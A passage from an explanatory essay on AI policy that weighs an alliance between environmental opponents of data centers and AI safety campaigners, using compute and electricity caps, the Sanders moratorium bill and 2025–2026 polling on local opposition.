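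| Polluting and safe | Clean it up, move it or stop it | No objection | Blocks the site |
| Polluting and dangerous | Clean it up, move it or stop it | Stop it | Blocks the site but allows training on existing chips |

A clean but dangerous AI system is the harder case for an alliance between environmental and safety advocates, because a law that gave faster permits to data centers with good environmental scores, as the EU plans to do, would help the system's developer build it sooner. If the system were polluting but safe, a safety-based pause would not reduce the exhaust that people living nearby breathe.

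Environmental and safety campaigners would both try to block a system that is polluting and dangerous, but their agreement is fragile. If the developer replaced its gas turbines with solar panels and piped in recycled water, most of the environmental objection would disappear, but the model would be just as dangerous. Safety campaigners would have no reason to keep opposing the system if the developer made the model safe, even if it kept the turbines.

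Danger is much harder to measure than pollution. A regulator can meter electricity and sample the air, but a model's dangerous abilities may only emerge after training, and tests can miss them. Safety advocates therefore tend to want a halt on every model above some level of compute, including many that would turn out to be harmless. This rule would often cover a large system even if it was both safe and clean.

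The most capable models take the most compute, which uses a lot of electricity, so a large power draw is a rough sign of both environmental harm and safety risk. One law can therefore appeal to both environmental and safety advocates. But power draw is a poor sign of danger, because much of the electricity at AI-focused sites goes to things like social media feeds and video generators.

The two sets of reasons also differ enormously in scale. Someone who accepts Hinton's estimate already has an overwhelming reason to stop training frontier models, and the 150,000 tons of carbon dioxide from a training run like Grok 4's make no practical difference to it. Environmental grounds alone have to justify a limit for someone who thinks the risk of catastrophe is zero. Environmental arguments can therefore bring safety campaigners many allies, but they barely strengthen the argument for a safety pause.

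### Whether cheaper computing helps

Efficiency divides the two cases most sharply. Suppose a government wants to hold AI at its present level. It could cap the electricity that AI uses or cap the total compute, and on the first day the two caps would have the same effect. In 2025 the electricity needed for each unit of compute fell by about half. If that continued, the caps would soon diverge:

| Years after the cap | Compute allowed under an electricity cap | Electricity used under a compute cap |
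|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 100% |
| 1 | 2× | 50% |
| 3 | 8× | 12.5% |
| 5 | 32× | 3% |

An electricity cap would still limit environmental harm after five years, but developers would have 32 times as much compute for training dangerous models. A compute cap would go far beyond what most climate campaigners ask for, and it would block computing that had become nearly harmless to the environment.

Even a compute cap becomes a weaker safety measure over time, because better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same amount of compute. Suppose a dangerous ability requires ten times the compute that the cap allows, and better algorithms cut that requirement by two-thirds every year. Developers would reach the ability without breaking the cap in a little over two years (ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1). Safety advocates would have to keep lowering the cap to prevent this, while environmental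 campaigners could accept repeated increases.

Cheaper computing also puts powerful models within reach of more people, some of them malicious or careless. But researchers can also afford more safety tests, so the overall effect on risk is uncertain. If the rebound effect cancels the whole saving, efficiency helps neither the environment nor safety, because electricity use stays the same while the models keep growing.

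The ban on upgrades in Sanders's bill would probably stop an owner from replacing old chips with new ones that do the same work with half the electricity. An environmental law would normally encourage that replacement, but a safety advocate would want to stop it because the owner could instead use the new chips to do twice as much work with the same electricity.

The two halts would also end under different conditions. Engineers can build clean power and legislators can write rules on water and noise, and inspectors can verify both. In the statement the bill quotes, Hinton, Bengio and others call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Those conditions are much harder to meet, and nobody knows how long that would take or exactly what evidence would be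 enough. A halt that required both sets of conditions would last until the slower set was met, so construction might remain halted by an unsolved problem in computer science even after environmental groups had won everything they asked for.

### The case for an alliance

Safety campaigners have good arguments but draw small crowds. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports on a March 2026 march in San Francisco, the largest AI safety protest in American history. It drew 200 people, compared with about 25 at earlier protests. Six months before the march, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents, to oppose a data center reportedly meant for Meta. More than 100 spoke, and the meeting ran past two in the morning. The township paused data-center development for six months, and the developer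 withdrew.

Nationally, more than 25 projects were canceled in 2025 after local opposition, and 40% of projects that met such opposition were canceled, according to a Heatmap analysis cited by Understanding AI. The pace has since increased, and Fortune (2026) reports that opponents delayed or blocked at least 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026.

Local opponents of data centers also have legal tools that safety advocates lack. A county can refuse zoning, a state can refuse an air permit for gas turbines, and a utility can make a developer wait for a grid connection, but no agency issues permits for training runs. Some safety advocates would therefore support local bans they think are badly designed in return for a say in the wording, such as a clause in a county ordinance against releasing untested models. The county probably couldn't enforce that clause, but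 it would prompt residents to ask what an untested model is.

A reader of Purser's essay in Asterisk defends the federal bill on similar grounds, arguing that people who came to the issue because of water or jobs might listen to a warning about catastrophic risk from someone who took those worries seriously. The reader compares this with the movement to build more housing, in which property developers, young renters and socialists cooperate even though some of them detest one another.

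The comparison is only partly reassuring, because those housing campaigners all want more homes. Opponents of a data center in Howell Township might be content to see it built in Ohio instead, which would achieve nothing for safety campaigners.

### The case against it

Andy Masley worries about catastrophic risk from AI, and people often ask why he objects to misleading claims that might slow it down. He argues that local bans miss frontier training, and he also worries about how politicians will get credit for being tough on AI. If one candidate wants to ban data centers and another wants to strictly regulate dangerous models, voters may see the first as tougher, even though the ban doesn't restrict the most dangerous work. A legislature that has passed a moratorium may also tell the next person who proposes an AI law that it has already dealt with AI.

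Attention may not work this way. A first law can also make a second one easier to pass, and the federal bill requires safety legislation before construction can resume. Masley's worry applies much better to a state or county ban that doesn't cover models.

Masley also objects to the false statistics. He says safety advocates are asking people to believe something that sounds like science fiction, so they need a reputation for accuracy on subjects that anyone can check. If they repeat that every chatbot prompt uses a bottle of water, people who discover the mistake will reasonably doubt their other claims. He adds that bad arguments attract people who don't check arguments, and the field needs people with careful judgment.

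Masley knows of no safety group that uses bad statistics about data centers to win support, but PauseAI's "billions of tons" looks like an example. He wants the whole movement to correct its mistakes, as he did when he retracted a claim about a survey. He had cited it as showing that support for data centers rose by 31 points when people learned that a site would recycle its water. A commenter pointed out that 31% was the share of respondents who had become more supportive, which doesn't show how much overall support rose.

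Climate and safety campaigners could still form an alliance based on accurate claims. Masley himself counts the pollution from xAI's turbines in Memphis among the real harms, and xAI trained a frontier model there, so both groups could protest at that site without exaggerating. But the site is unusual, and a campaign limited to places like it would be much smaller than the present one.

Masley also objects that many environmental critics describe AI as useless, while safety advocates describe it as dangerously powerful. He thinks the environmental claims make people less willing to consider the risk. It's hard to believe both that a prompt is a shameful waste of energy and that it is doing something astonishing. Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labor, told Understanding AI that Sanders's talk of existential risk alienated some people on the labor left. From the safety side,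 the programmer Phil Hazelden went to a London protest that PauseAI had organized with a left-leaning group and thought most of the speeches were generic complaints about big technology companies.

The environmental case for limiting AI conflicts with calls for a safety pause only for people who say that AI does nothing useful. Someone who calls AI worthless software has little reason to fear that it will escape human control. But the environmental case requires only that the harm prevented be greater than the benefits forgone, which could be true even if the AI system were extremely capable. A campaigner who believed there was even a small risk of catastrophe would have a stronger case for a limit, because the expected harm would be larger. An unreliable system can also be dangerous if a hospital or an army trusts it.

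Other safety advocates worry that if voters come to see AI safety as part of left-wing environmentalism, Republicans may oppose later laws on compute or model testing that they might otherwise have accepted. Purser thinks a moratorium led by progressives could have that effect, or could instead push Republicans to think harder about AI policy. The evidence so far is mixed. Josh Hawley, a conservative senator from Missouri, told a reporter that the moratorium was getting at a "real concern". In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht notes that Sanders has taken up the safety movement's strongest arguments, but Leicht would still rather make small adjustments to AI's present course than try to halt it.

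Masley says the main way his skepticism could be badly wrong is if the backlash leads to a national moratorium with strict export controls, which he thinks might be good policy. S. 4214, the federal bill, contains both. His argument is therefore strong against joining a fight over one county's zoning, but it doesn't rule out a safety advocate supporting the bill.

### Why people oppose data centers

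The value of an alliance depends partly on what its members object to. Polls show that opposition to data centers has grown very fast. In August 2025 Americans were about evenly divided on a data center near their home, with 43% in support and 42% opposed. A year later 75% were opposed, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026), which covers four Heatmap polls that used identical wording. Strong support fell from 13% to 4%.

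Heatmap's polls offer some evidence of why people oppose data centers. Meyer (2026) reports in *The Backlash to the Boom* that the share of people who blame data centers for rising electricity costs grew from 28% in August 2025 to 53% in May 2026. In the May poll, 45% were pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives and 55% about its effect on society. Heatmap concluded that both power prices and pessimism about AI were driving opposition. But Heatmap measured these opinions separately and didn't ask opponents for their reasons, so the poll can't show whether people who dislike AI oppose data centers for that reason or for another, such as noise.

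Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* describes an April 2026 poll that asked people to give their reasons in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned resource use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, and about a fifth each mentioned local quality of life and economic costs such as higher bills. Most of the remaining reasons concerned AI itself. Masley calculates from Gallup's categories that between 14% and 27% of opponents mentioned AI.

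Polls give different results when they offer people a list of concerns. In Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town*, 44% of respondents chose job losses from AI or automation and 37% chose AI changing society for the worse. Higher energy or water prices still came first, at 59%, and 50% chose environmental harm. People rarely write down every concern they have, but they readily tick one on a list. AI is probably the main reason a minority of opponents object to data centers, and an additional reason for many more.

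Polling trends favor Masley's view that the backlash is mostly about the data centers themselves. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to local data centers rose 12 points in four months of 2026, to 61%, while the share of people who expected AI to harm the country stayed at 39%. Steady opinions of AI can't easily explain a sudden rise in opposition to data centers, though they may have made people quicker to believe bad news about the centers.

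Two other findings suggest that AI matters more to people's views of data centers than they say. Researchers at the University of Virginia compared attitudes to data centers, warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills in a randomized survey experiment. They concluded in the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) that people judge the other facilities on their merits but treat a proposed data center as a question about the whole AI industry. A poll for the technology think tank ITIF found less support for a data center when respondents were told it was for training AI. Harvard's Salata Institute reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the Virginia team, finding that people judge data centers much as they judge other industrial projects. It also found that expectations about local quality of life predict opposition better than expectations about electricity prices.

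Many opponents don't live near a data center. Only 8% of those in a poll by the advisory firm Milltown Partners knew of one near their home, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). Miquel Vila, who tracks the protests for Data Center Watch, told Fortune that such people see data centers as the embodiment of AI and that "what they oppose is AI." They may be better allies for a safety campaign than residents who only want a project to go somewhere else. But people can oppose AI because they fear for their jobs or hate fake videos, and the polls don't show how many of these opponents worry about catastrophe.

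Support for a halt also depends on the alternatives in the question. In Heatmap's May poll, a majority backed a national moratorium in some form, and 40% backed it strongly. In July, *Data Center National Polling* (2026), a survey for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gave voters a choice between a halt and clear rules on transparency, community input and electricity bills. Only 23% chose the halt, while 57% chose the rules. Many moratorium supporters would apparently accept milder measures, none of which would slow the training of a dangerous model.
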